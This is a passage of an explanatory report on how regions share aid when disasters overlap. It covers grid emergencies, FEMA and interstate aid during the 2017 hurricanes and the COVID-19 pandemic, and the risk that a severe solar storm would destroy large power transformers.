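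The heat covered the whole western United States. According to CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), from the state's grid operator and its partner agencies, the heat pushed demand past the planning targets, and the planning process was not designed for such a heatwave. Greentech Media's *Report Cites Planning, Market Failures at Root of California’s Rolling Blackouts* adds that the regional heat undermined California's reliance on power from other states. Imports were only part of the problem. The final official analysis, which the state's utility regulator, the CPUC (2021), issued with the other agencies, attributes the blackouts to a combination of extreme weather, resource planning and market practices.

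Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, is a purer case of the helpers being hit too. At the worst point, nearly 90,000 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out, FERC reported. Including plants that were already offline, about 18 percent of the expected supply in the American part of the eastern grid was unavailable, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*.

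The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, started to lose plants at one in the morning on 23 December. Neighbouring grids first sent it emergency power, according to a timeline in *Winter Storm Blackouts*, by the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy. With 6,500 megawatts of its plants out, that help was not enough, and TVA began rolling blackouts. These lasted nearly eight hours in total over two days and cut up to 3,000 megawatts of demand at once, FERC (2023) found.

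TVA was supposed to be one of the helpers. Two Kentucky utilities, Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, belonged to a group that shared emergency reserves with it. When the two companies' own plants failed, the group withdrew its capacity and their imports shrank. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) traced both losses to plant failures and rising demand in TVA's territory and in PJM, the large grid to the north and east. The two companies then ordered blackouts of this kind for the first time.

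Warning time did little to help. Forecasters saw the cold coming from 14 December, and it was the fifth time in eleven years that cold weather had knocked out enough plants to endanger the grid. A forecast gives line crews time to prepare, but the utilities needed plants that would run in the cold.

Southeastern operators cut more than 5,000 megawatts of demand, a small fraction of the 90,000 that was missing. Reserves and trade between neighbours covered the rest, and most customers noticed nothing. Members of a sharing group each hold less reserve than they would alone, so a shortage starts abruptly on the day they all need that reserve. After that, the shortage grows as fast as the missing power does, and operators can spread it by switching off districts in turn. If they acted too slowly, the grid could collapse in a cascade, which would be far worse.

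### Firefighters and clean-up crews

American fire agencies lend each other crews, engines and aircraft through a national coordination centre in Boise, Idaho. The arrangement relies on fires reaching different regions at different times, so that each region can help the others in turn. Fires usually peak in the Southwest in early summer and in southern California in the autumn, so the same crew can work in both. When several regions dry out in the same weeks, they have less to lend each other.

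FEMA has 28 urban search and rescue task forces, which draw on state and local emergency responders. At the height of the 2017 hurricane season, all 28 were deployed at once. They saved or assisted nearly 9,500 people, but no fresh team would have been available if an earthquake had struck in those weeks.

The wildfires that followed had killed 44 people and damaged or destroyed nearly 10,000 buildings by the end of November. FEMA reported that they required more work from the Defense Department than Texas and Florida had needed together. Clean-up contractors were in short supply across the country, according to GAO, and debris stayed on the ground for longer. That delays rebuilding, which can't start until the rubble is cleared.

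### Does the harm rise gradually or suddenly?

The rebuilding model gives a rough idea of what to expect when ten equal regions help each other and every region that escapes the disaster sends out the same amount of aid. If one region is hit, nine others send it aid, but if five are hit, the remaining five have to split their aid among them, so each stricken region gets a ninth as much. The table shows how many weeks a stricken region takes to get from 10 percent of its economy to 90 percent, with the same invented parameters as before.

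| Regions hit, out of ten | One industry | Linked industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 21 | 27 |
| 5 | 34 | 54 |
| 9 | 42 | 103 |
| 10 | 44 | 133 |

The recovery delay grows steadily as more regions go down, without a sudden jump. In the single-industry version, most of the delay has already built up by the time half of the regions are down. In the version where repairs need several industries at once, the last few regions to go down add more to the delay.

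Once the model includes decay, at the same one percent a week as before, hitting one more region can turn recovery into decline. With linked industries, a region that keeps a tenth of its economy still recovers when nine of the ten regions are hit, because the one region left unhit sends just enough help to get it started. If all ten are hit, its economy shrinks.

Real aid is shared less evenly than this. It goes to whoever asks first or is easiest to reach, and it comes in whole units. A region that asks for an incident management team when none is left gets no team. Fixed reserves therefore add sudden steps to an otherwise fairly smooth curve.

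The evidence for those steps is good in the electricity cases, where the megawatts are on record and the official inquiries agree that the neighbours were short of power too. It is weaker for the 2017 hurricanes. FEMA did run out of teams and warehouse stock, but Puerto Rico's slow recovery would be a poor basis for estimating how much each further overlapping disaster delays recovery, because it is a single case with too many causes.

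None of these cases falls in the lower rows of the table. The hurricanes and fires of 2017 affected about 47 million people, nearly 15 percent of the American population, so the other 85 percent could send crews, staff and money. The blackouts of 2020 and 2022 ended within hours or a couple of days, once the weather eased and the neighbours had power to spare again.

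## What did the pandemic show about aid when every place was hit?

In the spring of 2020 every American state faced the same emergency, and states lent each other very little of what their hospitals needed. Pooled reserves can be expected to help little when every member needs them at once. Yet the worst-hit places did get help, and many of the shortages eased within months, because of two features of the pandemic. The virus peaked in different places at different times, so nurses and machines could move to where they were needed most. It also left factories, power stations and aircraft undamaged, so companies could make more of the missing goods and fly them in. The pandemic's lessons apply to other worldwide failures mostly if those failures would share these two features.

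### Fifty-seven disasters at once

President Trump declared a nationwide emergency on 13 March 2020. He later approved 57 major disaster declarations, which release federal money and staff, for the 50 states, the District of Columbia, five territories and the Seminole Tribe of Florida (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021, *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*). According to *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), no president had previously declared a major disaster for an infectious disease or for the whole country at once.

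FEMA had to manage all 57 at the same time, and its usual way of distributing supplies didn't fit. In most disasters the agency has plenty of supplies and moves them from unaffected areas to the small part of the country that needs them. Headquarters sends goods to FEMA's ten regional offices, and each office divides them among its states. In 2020 every region was short of protective equipment, so headquarters had to decide for the whole nation who got what. These details come from FEMA's assessment of its own work up to September 2020, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021).

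States and other governments filed 8,973 formal requests for federal help by October 2020, compared with 2,068 in all of 2019 and 5,485 in the hurricane year of 2017. Some states hadn't filed one for five years and had to learn the procedure during the emergency.

In *Weaponizing mutual aid*, Greer (2021) describes ordinary requests for help as moving outwards. A town uses its own resources first, then asks its region, the state, the federal government and finally other countries. In 2020, a town could ask for masks at every level without finding anyone who had spares.

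### What the states lent each other

EMAC lets a state keep whatever it needs to protect itself, and in an epidemic that can include almost everything in a hospital. The National Emergency Management Association acknowledged in *California Shares Lifesaving Ventilators with Hard Hit States Through EMAC* (2020), a press release of 9 April, that mutual aid for COVID-19 "has been limited". States were reluctant to lend medical staff and equipment that their own residents might need at any moment.

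California's loan of 500 ventilators was the main exception. Governor Gavin Newsom first offered them to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical goods (California Governor's Office, *California to Send 500 State-Owned Ventilators to the National Stockpile*, 2020), but they went to other states through EMAC instead. Illinois, New York and New Jersey got 100 each, and Maryland, Delaware, Nevada and the District of Columbia were to share the other 200 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Illinois receives 100 ventilators from California*). National Guard aircraft flew them east, 200 to a plane (Cossel, *California Air National Guard flies ventilators to 4 states*, 2020).

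California could lend ventilators for two reasons. Its hospitals had bought thousands of them in a few weeks, raising their total from 7,587 to 11,036, and the state's forecasters didn't expect its own peak until May. The Los Angeles Times' *California has enough ventilators for now, Newsom says* (2020) reports both facts. In PBS's *California to loan 500 ventilators to national stockpile* (2020), a spokesman for the governor also said that California wasn't yet in as dire a situation as New York.

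The loan was generous for a state with its own wave on the way, but it was small. It equalled about 4.5 percent of the ventilators in California's hospitals and less than half a percent of the 133,239 that states requested from the federal government in the second half of March. Two other states lent protective equipment and a public health management team.

Health workers were harder to lend than machines. CSG Midwest reports that those who went to another state had to quarantine for 14 days when they came home. A nurse who worked away for four weeks was therefore missing from her own hospital for six. To get around this, EMAC's administrators turned to telehealth. They drafted an order that governors could sign to let doctors from other states treat patients by telephone or video, and several governors issued one. Remote doctors could advise on treatment, but hospitals still needed staff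 on site for physical care such as turning patients.

Meanwhile, the compact kept working for other emergencies. States sent each other more than 3,600 people in 2020 for wildfires, hurricanes and civil unrest, according to NEMA (2024). That was close to the average of roughly 3,500 a year from 2016 to 2019, excluding 2017 with its hurricanes and wildfires. Fourteen states sent 787 people to the California fires, and 36 states sent 238 to Oregon, according to EMAC. States stopped lending what the pandemic had made scarce, but they still lent building inspectors and fire crews.

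### How the shortage of protective equipment arose

A hospital that runs short of masks normally calls its distributor, which ships more from a warehouse elsewhere. Six companies distribute about 90 percent of the protective equipment and medical supplies in the United States. In March 2020 all their customers needed more at once, so the companies couldn't cover shortages at one warehouse with stock from another.

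American factories could not meet the need either, because large-scale production had moved to Asia. Federal officials had seen the risk during the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, but production stayed there. Ships from Asia took 30 to 45 days. If a distributor had ordered masks on 13 March, the day of the nationwide emergency, and the factory had shipped them that day, they would have arrived between 12 and 27 April. By mid-April the states' use of ventilators was already falling. Air freight was faster, but too expensive for distributors to pay for on their own.

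Governments then competed for the existing stock. On 25 March the State Department asked American missions abroad to look for protective equipment that other countries might supply. Nine days later FEMA and the customs service announced that they would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to keep scarce medical goods in the country. FEMA then restricted exports of the protective equipment it considered critical.

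An export restriction works like the EMAC clause that lets a state keep what it needs, except that it also stops private companies from selling abroad. It makes sense for a country that produces the goods, but it leaves less for everyone else, and a country that imports most of its masks does badly if exporters restrict sales. The United States was mainly an importer. Help between countries didn't stop altogether, though, and the United States received more than 35 million items of protective equipment from 21 foreign partners by the end of September.

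Buyers made the shortage look worse than it was by ordering more than they needed. Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 masks, and a supplier with 500 fills the same fraction of every order. Each hospital gets 50. If one hospital orders 200 instead, it gets 91, while the others get 45. Once the others learn to do the same, each is back to 50 masks, but the supplier now has orders for 2,000 and can't tell who really needs them.

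The states seem to have done something like this. They asked FEMA for up to 60 days' worth of supplies when the country was struggling to cover one week. The stockpile had 16,600 ventilators ready to send in March, and requests from 16 to 31 March totalled eight times that number. States probably acted more from fear than cunning, because early forecasts of hospital admissions were very uncertain and they prepared for the worst. From 1 April FEMA required states to support their ventilator requests with figures on current supply, occupied beds and the intensive care beds they could add. Requests from April through August totalled fewer than 23,000 ventilators.

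States also tried to stop competing with each other. Seven north-eastern governors agreed in early May to look for suppliers together and combine their orders, but by then the shortages were beginning to ease, and the group turned to coordinating when restaurants and beaches would reopen. Michigan and Ohio joined a six-state group that negotiated bulk purchases of COVID-19 tests.

Hospitals competed for staff too. Demand for nurses and respiratory therapists overwhelmed temporary staffing agencies and set off bidding wars, according to *State Responses to Address Workforce Needs in the Initial Wave* (2021) from HWTAC, a health workforce research centre. Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during and after COVID* reports that travel nursing, in which nurses take short contracts away from home, grew by about 35 percent in 2020 and another 40 percent in 2021, nearly doubling in two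 years, and that pay averaged $154 an hour.

High pay brings some nurses back to work, but mostly it moves them from one hospital to another, leaving the first more short-staffed. Hospitals could free some of their own staff by postponing work that could wait, and New York's mayor ordered the city's hospitals to cancel elective surgery from 20 March.

### Project Airbridge and the factories

Because ships were slow, FEMA chartered aircraft. Under Project Airbridge it paid for the flights and fuel, while the six distributors bought the goods from foreign factories and handled the rest of the delivery. In return, the distributors agreed to send at least half of each cargo to counties that the government listed as hot spots and to sell at a reasonable price. From 30 March to 29 June, 249 flights brought about 1.7 billion items from China, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Cambodia, Turkey and Honduras.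 The journey took about 5 days.

Gloves made up 83 percent of those items. For comparison, the totals below cover everything that FEMA, the health department and private companies delivered to state and local governments up to 27 September, probably including much of what the flights carried.

| Item | Carried by Airbridge | All deliveries to 27 September | Airbridge as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
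| Gloves | 1.44 billion | 28.6 billion | 5% |
| Gowns and coveralls | 207 million | 432 million | 48% |
| Surgical and face masks | 68 million | 1.1 billion | 6% |
| N95 respirators | 1.8 million | 249 million | 0.7% |

Airbridge mattered a lot for gowns but hardly at all for N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that hospitals wanted most. It helped mainly by delivering goods sooner. It brought in 78 percent of its items in April, weeks before they would have arrived by sea. Flying a shipment took 5 days instead of 30 to 45, but that gain of about a month came only once, because aircraft added little after the sea shipments ordered in March began to arrive. FEMA described the project as a way to gain time until the sea freight arrived, and ended the flights once it had.

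The Airbridge flights didn't increase the number of gowns in the world. Other countries wanted the same goods from the same factories, so some of the supplies Airbridge brought to American hospitals might otherwise have gone to them.

Extra production was the more lasting remedy. Three textile manufacturers contracted to make 88.6 million reusable gowns, and a medical manufacturer and a retailer together supplied 8.4 million more within three months. FEMA's western office and the California government helped a Chinese carmaker get approval for plants in China that the carmaker had converted to make masks. The federal government bought 220 million respirators through six priority orders. By September it had more than 138,000 ventilators, over eight times the number in March.

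Officials handled some of this badly. FEMA's business desk received more than 8,000 messages and offers, and many companies complained that nobody followed up. In September the Government Accountability Office still found shortages of certain protective equipment and testing supplies. But within six months the country, which couldn't meet a week's demand at first, had multiplied its stock of the most complex machine on the list. It could do so because assembly lines, power and transport were all working.

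### Helpers who were between waves

New York was the centre of the American epidemic in March. In July and August case counts levelled off or fell in the coastal states and rose in the middle of the country. A state that was past its worst, or hadn't reached it yet, could help the others, as an undamaged neighbour does after a hurricane.

The federal health department relaxed its licensing rules early on, which helped doctors and nurses from elsewhere work in New York and New Jersey, according to *Drawing Parallels Among Past Public Health Crises and COVID-19*. By November, some New York City nurses were travelling to parts of the country where the virus was worse, Good Morning America reported. This was ordinary mutual aid, in which New York returned the help about half a year after receiving it.

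Federal agencies also moved staff from place to place. By mid-October 2020 the military had assigned 3,840 medical staff to 134 missions at 47 hospitals and nine temporary care sites in ten states, according to Army Times' *DoD's historic COVID response has pulled from every branch* (2020). Over 1,000 employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals nationwide, volunteered for more than 3,700 deployments. They averaged three or four deployments each, so the same volunteers could serve several outbreaks.

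According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), about 1,275 military medical staff had worked in 30 states and the Navajo Nation since August 2021. That is about 40 people per state, compared with nearly 400 in 2020. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but each place seems to have received much less help when more places were in trouble at once.

States also had trouble finding staff. The Miami Herald reported that Florida was at one point looking for 2,500 nurses for 65 hospitals and had 1,471 in place, with another 754 on the way. In an undated notice, Ohio Emergency Medical Services passed on EMAC requests from Mississippi, Louisiana, Idaho, Oregon and Arkansas for hospital staff to work for 14 to 46 days. The notice doesn't record how many people Ohio sent, but it shows that states kept using the compact to request medical staff after its administrators had described them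 as hesitant to share.

### How much staggered peaks can save

A simple calculation shows how much the timing is worth. Suppose that two regions each have one wave, and that each needs 1,000 ventilators at its peak. The need rises and falls along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two weeks, so it stays above half of its peak for not quite five weeks. If the second region peaks D weeks after the first, the two together need this many machines in week t:

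1,000 × [exp(−t²/8) + exp(−(t − D)²/8)]

The largest value of this sum is the number they must own between them if they share. Without sharing they need 2,000.

| Weeks between the peaks | Ventilators needed with sharing | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,765 | 12% |
| 4 | 1,213 | 39% |
| 6 | 1,012 | 49% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 50% |

A gap of two weeks between two regions' peaks saves few machines, while a gap of six weeks saves almost as many as having a neighbour that is never hit. The savings grow with more regions. Ten regions that peak one after another, two weeks apart, need about 2,500 machines instead of 10,000. They can help one another even though all ten are hit over the year, because in any one week most of them have machines to spare.

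The calculation assumes that machines move instantly and that everyone knows when the peaks will come. In practice, a lender has to decide before it can be sure of its own peak. California lent its 500 ventilators about a month before its forecast peak, when nobody had much experience with such forecasts. A cautious governor might reasonably have refused, and if all governors refuse, none of the saving in the table occurs.

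Ventilator counts are the best check on how much room there was for sharing. On 12 May FEMA's analysts counted 106,069 ventilators across the country, and patients were using 29,192 of them, or 28 percent. Only one state or territory was using more than half of its supply. In principle, moving existing machines would have covered every shortage on that date. The count is weaker evidence for early April, because by 12 May the first peak had passed, the stock had grown and doctors had learned that many patients did better without a ventilator.

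A ventilator can't help anyone without a room, oxygen and a trained nurse. The Army Corps of Engineers and other agencies added more than 22,000 hospital beds, FEMA reports, and the military sent over 5,300 medical staff to hospitals and temporary sites. The supply of beds and machines could grow within months, but an intensive care nurse takes years to train, so most of what anyone could do about nurses was move them between regions as waves hit at different times. These counts don't measure how many patients the borrowed staff and machines kept alive.

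### A shock to every place but not to every kind of infrastructure

The pandemic was worldwide, but the economic damage was shallow. According to FEMA, American output fell at an annual rate of 32.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020, which is a drop of about 9.5 percent from the quarter before. In the rebuilding model, a region that has lost a tenth of its economy already counts as recovered. The long delays appear in regions that have lost half or nine-tenths.

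Much of the economic decline came from governors ordering shops and restaurants to close and from customers staying away, rather than from physical damage. To reopen, a restaurant needed permission, customers and perhaps a loan, but no crew to repair power lines. Some closures did last, and the restaurants' trade association estimated that by mid-September about 100,000 American restaurants had closed permanently or for the long term.

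The virus did not damage roads, ports, aircraft or telephones, so FEMA and its partners could deliver over 800 million items by late September. FedEx and UPS tracked some of the shipments. FEMA had most of its own staff work from home and trained others online.

Health care came closer to a real catastrophe. The workers who treated the sick were also among the people most likely to catch the disease. Hospitals in every region needed the same kinds of staff, and health workers elsewhere were often busy or in quarantine. Much of the help therefore came from parts of the economy that were still working in the same place or country, rather than from unaffected regions. Textile mills made gowns, the Army Corps of Engineers fitted out wards, and the National Guard, with more than 40,000 members on pandemic duty at the peak, distributed masks and helped with medical screening.

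The pandemic also hurt other industries by infecting their workers. Large outbreaks at meat-processing plants in the spring disrupted the food supply. The plants' machinery was intact, and FEMA could help keep them open by shipping masks and testing supplies. This outside help was small and inexpensive, but it worked only because other people could still make and deliver the masks.

FEMA also committed $42.6 billion in aid to individuals by the end of September 2020, more than four times its previous annual record. Money depends less on an unaffected region than other forms of aid do, because the federal government can borrow it. Money bought gowns and nurses' time once they were available, but in March, when both were scarce, extra money mostly determined who got them.

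### Which lessons carry over

Some of what happened in 2020 would probably happen again in a failure that disabled the means of repair as well.

States stop lending equipment before they run short themselves. During the pandemic they held it back because of forecasts, and much of the need they feared never came. In a sudden failure they would know even less about their own situation, so there's little reason to expect them to share more, at least in the first days.

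Dependence on one distant source of supply is also a general weakness. The states had different hospitals, governors and climates, but they bought masks through the same few distributors, from the same part of the world. Engineers call this kind of shared dependence a coupling factor. If the virus had stopped the factories in Asia, every state would have had a shortage, even if the virus had reached only some of them.

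Rationing also needs reliable information. FEMA began with several tracking systems that didn't exchange data, and most hospitals are private and had no way to send the government their stock figures. FEMA eventually built a tool that combined distributors' stocks, case counts and past requests to decide where goods should go. If the computers and telephones had failed too, the 133,239 ventilator requests would have been almost impossible to check.

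The successes carry over less well to a disaster that also stops transport, networks or factories. Project Airbridge needed aircraft, fuel, air traffic control and foreign factories with goods to sell, and losing any of these would have made its five-day journey much longer or impossible. Telehealth needed a network, and the growth in ventilator production needed parts from many suppliers, all of which had to be open. The pandemic offers almost no evidence of how fast people could restart production after such failures, because they never had to.

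The staggered peaks that let regions help each other in the pandemic may partly carry over to other disasters. The virus spread with travellers and took weeks or months to peak in successive regions. A power surge or a faulty software update can reach everywhere in minutes or hours, leaving no region with spare equipment to lend while it waits to be hit. Recovery can still be staggered. Portugal's grid got help from Spain's a few hours after both had collapsed, because part of Spain's was already running again. This works only if some places can restart on their own and what they restore is useful to the others. In the pandemic, by contrast, patients recovered and hospital wards emptied whether or not outside help came, so every region eventually had staff to lend.

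## How widespread and lasting would the damage from a severe solar storm be?

A severe solar storm could black out several regions within the same few minutes, leaving none of them free to help the others. Engineers mostly agree on this but disagree about how long the power would stay off. If the storm only shuts the grid down, operators could probably restore most of the supply within hours or days. If it also ruins hundreds of large transformers, some areas could wait months or even years for power, because factories build transformers to order and utilities keep few spares. Past storms point towards the shorter blackout, but the strongest storm on record struck in 1859, before power grids existed.

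### How a solar eruption reaches a transformer

The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. A fast cloud heading for the Earth arrives within a day. The one that caused the Carrington Event, the storm of September 1859, took 17.6 hours, according to *Solar storm risk to the North American electric grid*, a 2013 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The effect depends on the cloud's speed, its mass and the direction of its magnetic field, and a southward field does the most harm. Forecasters can watch the cloud leave the Sun, but they can measure its field only when it passes their satellites, 15 to 30 minutes before it reaches the Earth.

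When the cloud arrives, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and strengthens the electric currents high in the atmosphere that produce the aurora. This disturbance is called a geomagnetic storm. The changing field creates a voltage along the ground. Faster changes create larger voltages, so engineers measure a storm's local strength by how quickly the field changes, in nanotesla per minute (nT/min). The voltage drives current through whatever conducts best, such as long power lines, which the transformers at their ends connect to the earth. *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (Roodman, 2015), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares the lines to lightning rods.

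A transformer raises or lowers voltage using a magnetic field in a steel core. Grid current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, so the field normally swings equally far in both directions. Currents from a solar storm change so slowly by comparison that they act like a steady current in one direction, which pushes the field to one side. The core then reaches the limit of the magnetism it can carry during half of every cycle, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

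NERC's *Special Reliability Assessment* (2012) describes several ways the damage spreads from there. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids.) A saturated transformer draws much more reactive power, the power that flows back and forth to sustain magnetic fields and does no work for customers. A grid that runs short of reactive power can't maintain its voltage and may collapse. The transformer also distorts the current, which can cause protective devices to disconnect healthy equipment. The magnetic field leaks out of the core and heats the windings and nearby steel, which can burn the insulation and even melt copper.

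Québec's grid failed in the first two of these ways on 13 March 1989. Grid operators plan to survive the loss of any one component, and they usually have 10 to 30 minutes after a failure to prepare for the next. Québec's grid lost seven components in 57 seconds and was completely dark after 92 seconds, according to *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (Kappenman, 2010). Distorted currents had tripped several of the devices that supplied reactive power, just when the grid needed them most. Six million people lost electricity, and most had it back after nine hours.

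A quick grid collapse can also protect equipment, because a disconnected transformer stops heating. A grid that shuts down in 92 seconds may spare transformers that would have overheated if it had kept running for hours. Roodman calls this a paradoxical resilience. But a sudden shutdown can itself cause damage. When a large group of hydroelectric plants dropped off the Québec grid, the voltage surged and damaged two big transformers. Most of the dispute about lasting damage is over how often grids collapse before their transformers overheat.

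### Why many transformers are exposed at once, and which ones

A solar storm can cause grid failures across a continent at once, because every long power line under the disturbance carries the extra current at the same time. Repair crews can't get ahead of it. The storm does come in bursts, but they can be too close together for regions to share spare transformers. The 1989 storm ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where the current peaked about 14 hours after Québec lost power. That is far too little time for one region to finish with a spare transformer and pass it on, as states did with ventilators between waves of the pandemic.

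Exposure varies widely, mainly with magnetic latitude (distance from the magnetic equator). The atmospheric currents normally stay near the poles, so Scandinavia, Canada and the northern United States get the worst of most storms, but in extreme storms the currents spread towards the equator. Exposure is also higher over igneous rock, which conducts electricity badly, so more of the current flows through power lines, and near coasts, where conductive seawater strengthens the voltage. Longer and higher-voltage lines collect more current, and some transformer designs heat up more than others.

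Lloyd's combined these factors for every American county and found that the chance of a damaging current through an average transformer was more than a thousand times higher in the worst county than in the safest. The riskiest stretch runs from Washington to New York, and parts of the Midwest and the Gulf Coast also rank high. Low latitude gives only partial protection. South Africa lost several large transformers after the storms of late October 2003, although its magnetic latitude is about the same as that of the southern United States.

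### Hundreds of ruined transformers, or a few?

The estimate of mass destruction comes mainly from John Kappenman, an engineer at the consultancy Metatech, who wrote his 2010 study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He built a computer model of the American grid's high-voltage lines and checked it against currents that utilities had recorded in earlier storms. Then he applied a storm of 4,800 nT/min, about ten times the strength that brought down Québec, and counted the transformers whose current would pass a danger level. Since nobody knows exactly where that level lies, he used two, 90 amps per phase and 30 amps per phase. (A phase is one of the three circuits that make up a high-voltage line.)

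In the worst case, the country loses more than 70 percent of its electrical service at once. At the 90-amp level, the storm also endangers 94 of the transformers that connect large power plants to the grid in the north-eastern quarter of the country, and with them 15 percent of the region's generating capacity. At 30 amps, about 30 percent of that capacity is at risk, including most of the nuclear plants. Kappenman thought that recovery could plausibly take months in many areas, but wrote that he could predict the collapse with more certainty than the permanent damage.

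Kappenman had presented similar results at a workshop of the US National Academies in 2008. In his scenario, a repeat of the May 1921 storm would put more than 350 transformers at risk and leave 130 million people without power. The National Research Council's *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008), which records the workshop, is usually cited for the claim that recovery would take years. But it summarises what individual participants said, not a consensus of the Academies, so its large numbers and Kappenman's are not independent estimates.

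Roodman disputed the factor of ten, arguing that Kappenman had compared the most extreme reading at one spot in one storm with the general level across a wide area in another. In the storm of August 1972, for example, the disturbance reached about 2,200 nT/min at Meanook in Alberta, but a minute later that peak had split into two of about 700, and the level across much of North America was probably about 500. The map behind these numbers is based on only 14 instruments, which could have missed other hot spots.

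A denser network of 26 stations in Scandinavia and nearby Russia recorded the 2003 storm. The largest change over a full minute was 1,612 nT/min at a single station, while changes reached at least 500 nT/min across a large area. So widespread disturbances of about 500 nT/min have happened several times since utilities built modern grids, and they caused one big blackout and damaged a handful of transformers. Roodman judged that the Carrington Event was at most twice as strong as recent storms. Doubling 500 gives 1,000 nT/min, about a fifth of Kappenman's figure.

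The weak point of this argument is the short record. Instruments that measure the magnetic field every few seconds have existed only since the 1980s, and a cloud with the worst combination of speed, mass and magnetic direction may not have hit the Earth in that time. Roodman put the chance of a storm like that of 1859 at about 0.3 percent per decade, but he gives the upper limit as 4 percent in one place and 8.6 percent in another. Lloyd's used old sightings of the aurora to estimate that such a storm happens about once in 150 years, which is between 6 and 7 percent per decade. Neither estimate covers how much damage the storm would do on the ground.

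Lloyd's own estimate fell between the extremes. Its scientists simulated storms of Carrington strength, calculated the current through each large transformer, and modeled heating to find which ones would exceed a critical temperature. They assumed that a county would lose power if most of the transformers serving it failed. They estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans would be without power for between 16 days and one or two years, at a cost of $0.6 to 2.6 trillion. The duration would depend mostly on whether spare transformers were available. They also warned that losing 10 or 20 transformers could cause a long outage if all of them served the same densely populated part of the Atlantic coast.

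However, the study doesn't simulate voltage collapse, because that would have required a much more detailed model of the grid. A collapse would black out people far beyond the counties with damaged transformers, though probably only briefly for most of them. It would also disconnect some transformers before they overheated, so the study's count of ruined transformers may be too high.

NERC concluded in *Loss of Reactive Power, Voltage Instability Most Likely Outcome from GMD* (2012) that the most likely outcome of a severe storm over North America is a loss of reactive power, which could end in voltage collapse if operators don't manage it. Operators can recover from such a collapse in hours or days. But this finding is little help in judging the rare, worse outcome, which matters most to anyone planning for a failure without outside help. NERC also represents an industry that has reasons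 to prefer reassuring answers. Roodman noted that utilities, unlike airlines after a crash, face little pressure to publish what they learn about damage to their equipment.

### What the transformers themselves show

Laboratory tests are mostly reassuring. Engineers from Tokyo Electric Power and three Japanese manufacturers ran 200 amps of direct current through a scale model of a vulnerable transformer design. It heated by 110 degrees Celsius over 20 to 30 minutes and then stabilised, and the engineers judged that this would shorten a transformer's life only slightly. Finnish and Canadian tests of full-sized transformers came to similar conclusions. However, neither the Japanese nor the Finnish transformers were carrying a normal load, which would have made them hotter to begin with. Two engineers at ABB, a large manufacturer, calculated that protective equipment would disconnect the great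 majority of transformers before they suffered permanent harm. Their model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it.

The transformer failures in South Africa don't fit this pattern. Kappenman counts 15 after the 2003 storms, Lloyd's counts 12, and the paper Roodman relied on describes 8. The magnetic disturbance there never reached 100 nT/min. After the storms, gas from burning insulation began to build up in the transformers' cooling oil, and the transformers failed over the following months. The ABB engineers thought the currents were too weak to explain the failures.

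If 100 nT/min could destroy a dozen transformers in South Africa, the 500 nT/min that much of North America felt in 1989 should have destroyed far more than it apparently did. Roodman suggested that moderate currents may do more lasting harm than strong ones, because they are too weak to trip the protective equipment and so keep heating the transformer. A very large storm might then ruin few transformers in the north, where the grid collapses, and many further south over the next year. Slow failures would give factories more time to respond, but operators who restored power within a day wouldn't yet know how many transformers the storm had ruined.

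American and Canadian utilities have since examined their own networks, partly because regulators required it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that 11 of 13 companies interviewed had assessed their vulnerability, and that six of those 11 expected relatively small effects. GAO chose the 13 partly for their experience with solar storms, so they don't represent the whole industry. All 13 had procedures for operating the grid during a storm.

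The storm of 10 and 11 May 2024 tested some of these preparations. It was the largest in more than 20 years and reached G5, the top level on the American scale, according to the *After Action Report of the 2024 Space Weather Simulation Exercise* (2025) from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. No large blackout followed, and NOAA's forecasters credited warnings and good communication with reducing many of the storm's effects. This modestly supports the view that operators can keep the power on through a major storm. It is less informative about an extreme storm, because the 2024 storm was weaker than the one in 1989, and delayed damage like that in South Africa wouldn't have shown up that weekend.

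The most probable result of a Carrington-class storm seems to be a wide blackout lasting hours or days, with perhaps tens of transformers lost at once or over the following year. Losing hundreds seems unlikely but possible. Roodman put the chance of a catastrophe at well under one percent per decade but still thought the stakes justified more research, much of it cheap, since engineers can test transformers.

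### Why a lost transformer is hard to replace

Outside help after a hurricane is mostly repair crews, but they can do little about a high-voltage transformer burnt out by a solar storm. They usually can't repair it in the field, so the utility needs a new one. Manufacturers build each transformer for its place in the grid, with specific voltages, capacity and connections, so even two from the same maker may differ.

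The size and weight of large transformers also slow their replacement. An assembled one can weigh more than 450 tonnes with its oil. It is too heavy to fly, so one made overseas spends several weeks at sea. On land it may need a special railway wagon or a trailer about 90 metres long with more than 19 axles, and a route that civil engineers have checked for weak bridges. In normal times, authorities may ask for six months' notice of such a move. At the site, a trained team then spends days or weeks attaching the radiators, filling the transformer with oil and testing it.

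Getting a new transformer from a factory takes even longer. Around 2010, a buyer could expect to wait 5 to 16 months for a large one. By mid-2025, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units that connect power plants to the grid. Much of that time is spent in the queue, so a government could speed up the most urgent orders by delaying other customers. Those customers would include other countries, some of which might also have lost power.

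### What the spares cover

Utilities prepare for ordinary failures by sharing spares. One spare power plant transformer may serve as many as six sites, which works only while failures are rare and separate. In 1994 the utility that serves Chicago lost four power plant transformers in a month, possibly because of repeated weak solar storms, and had to borrow replacements from outside its own system.

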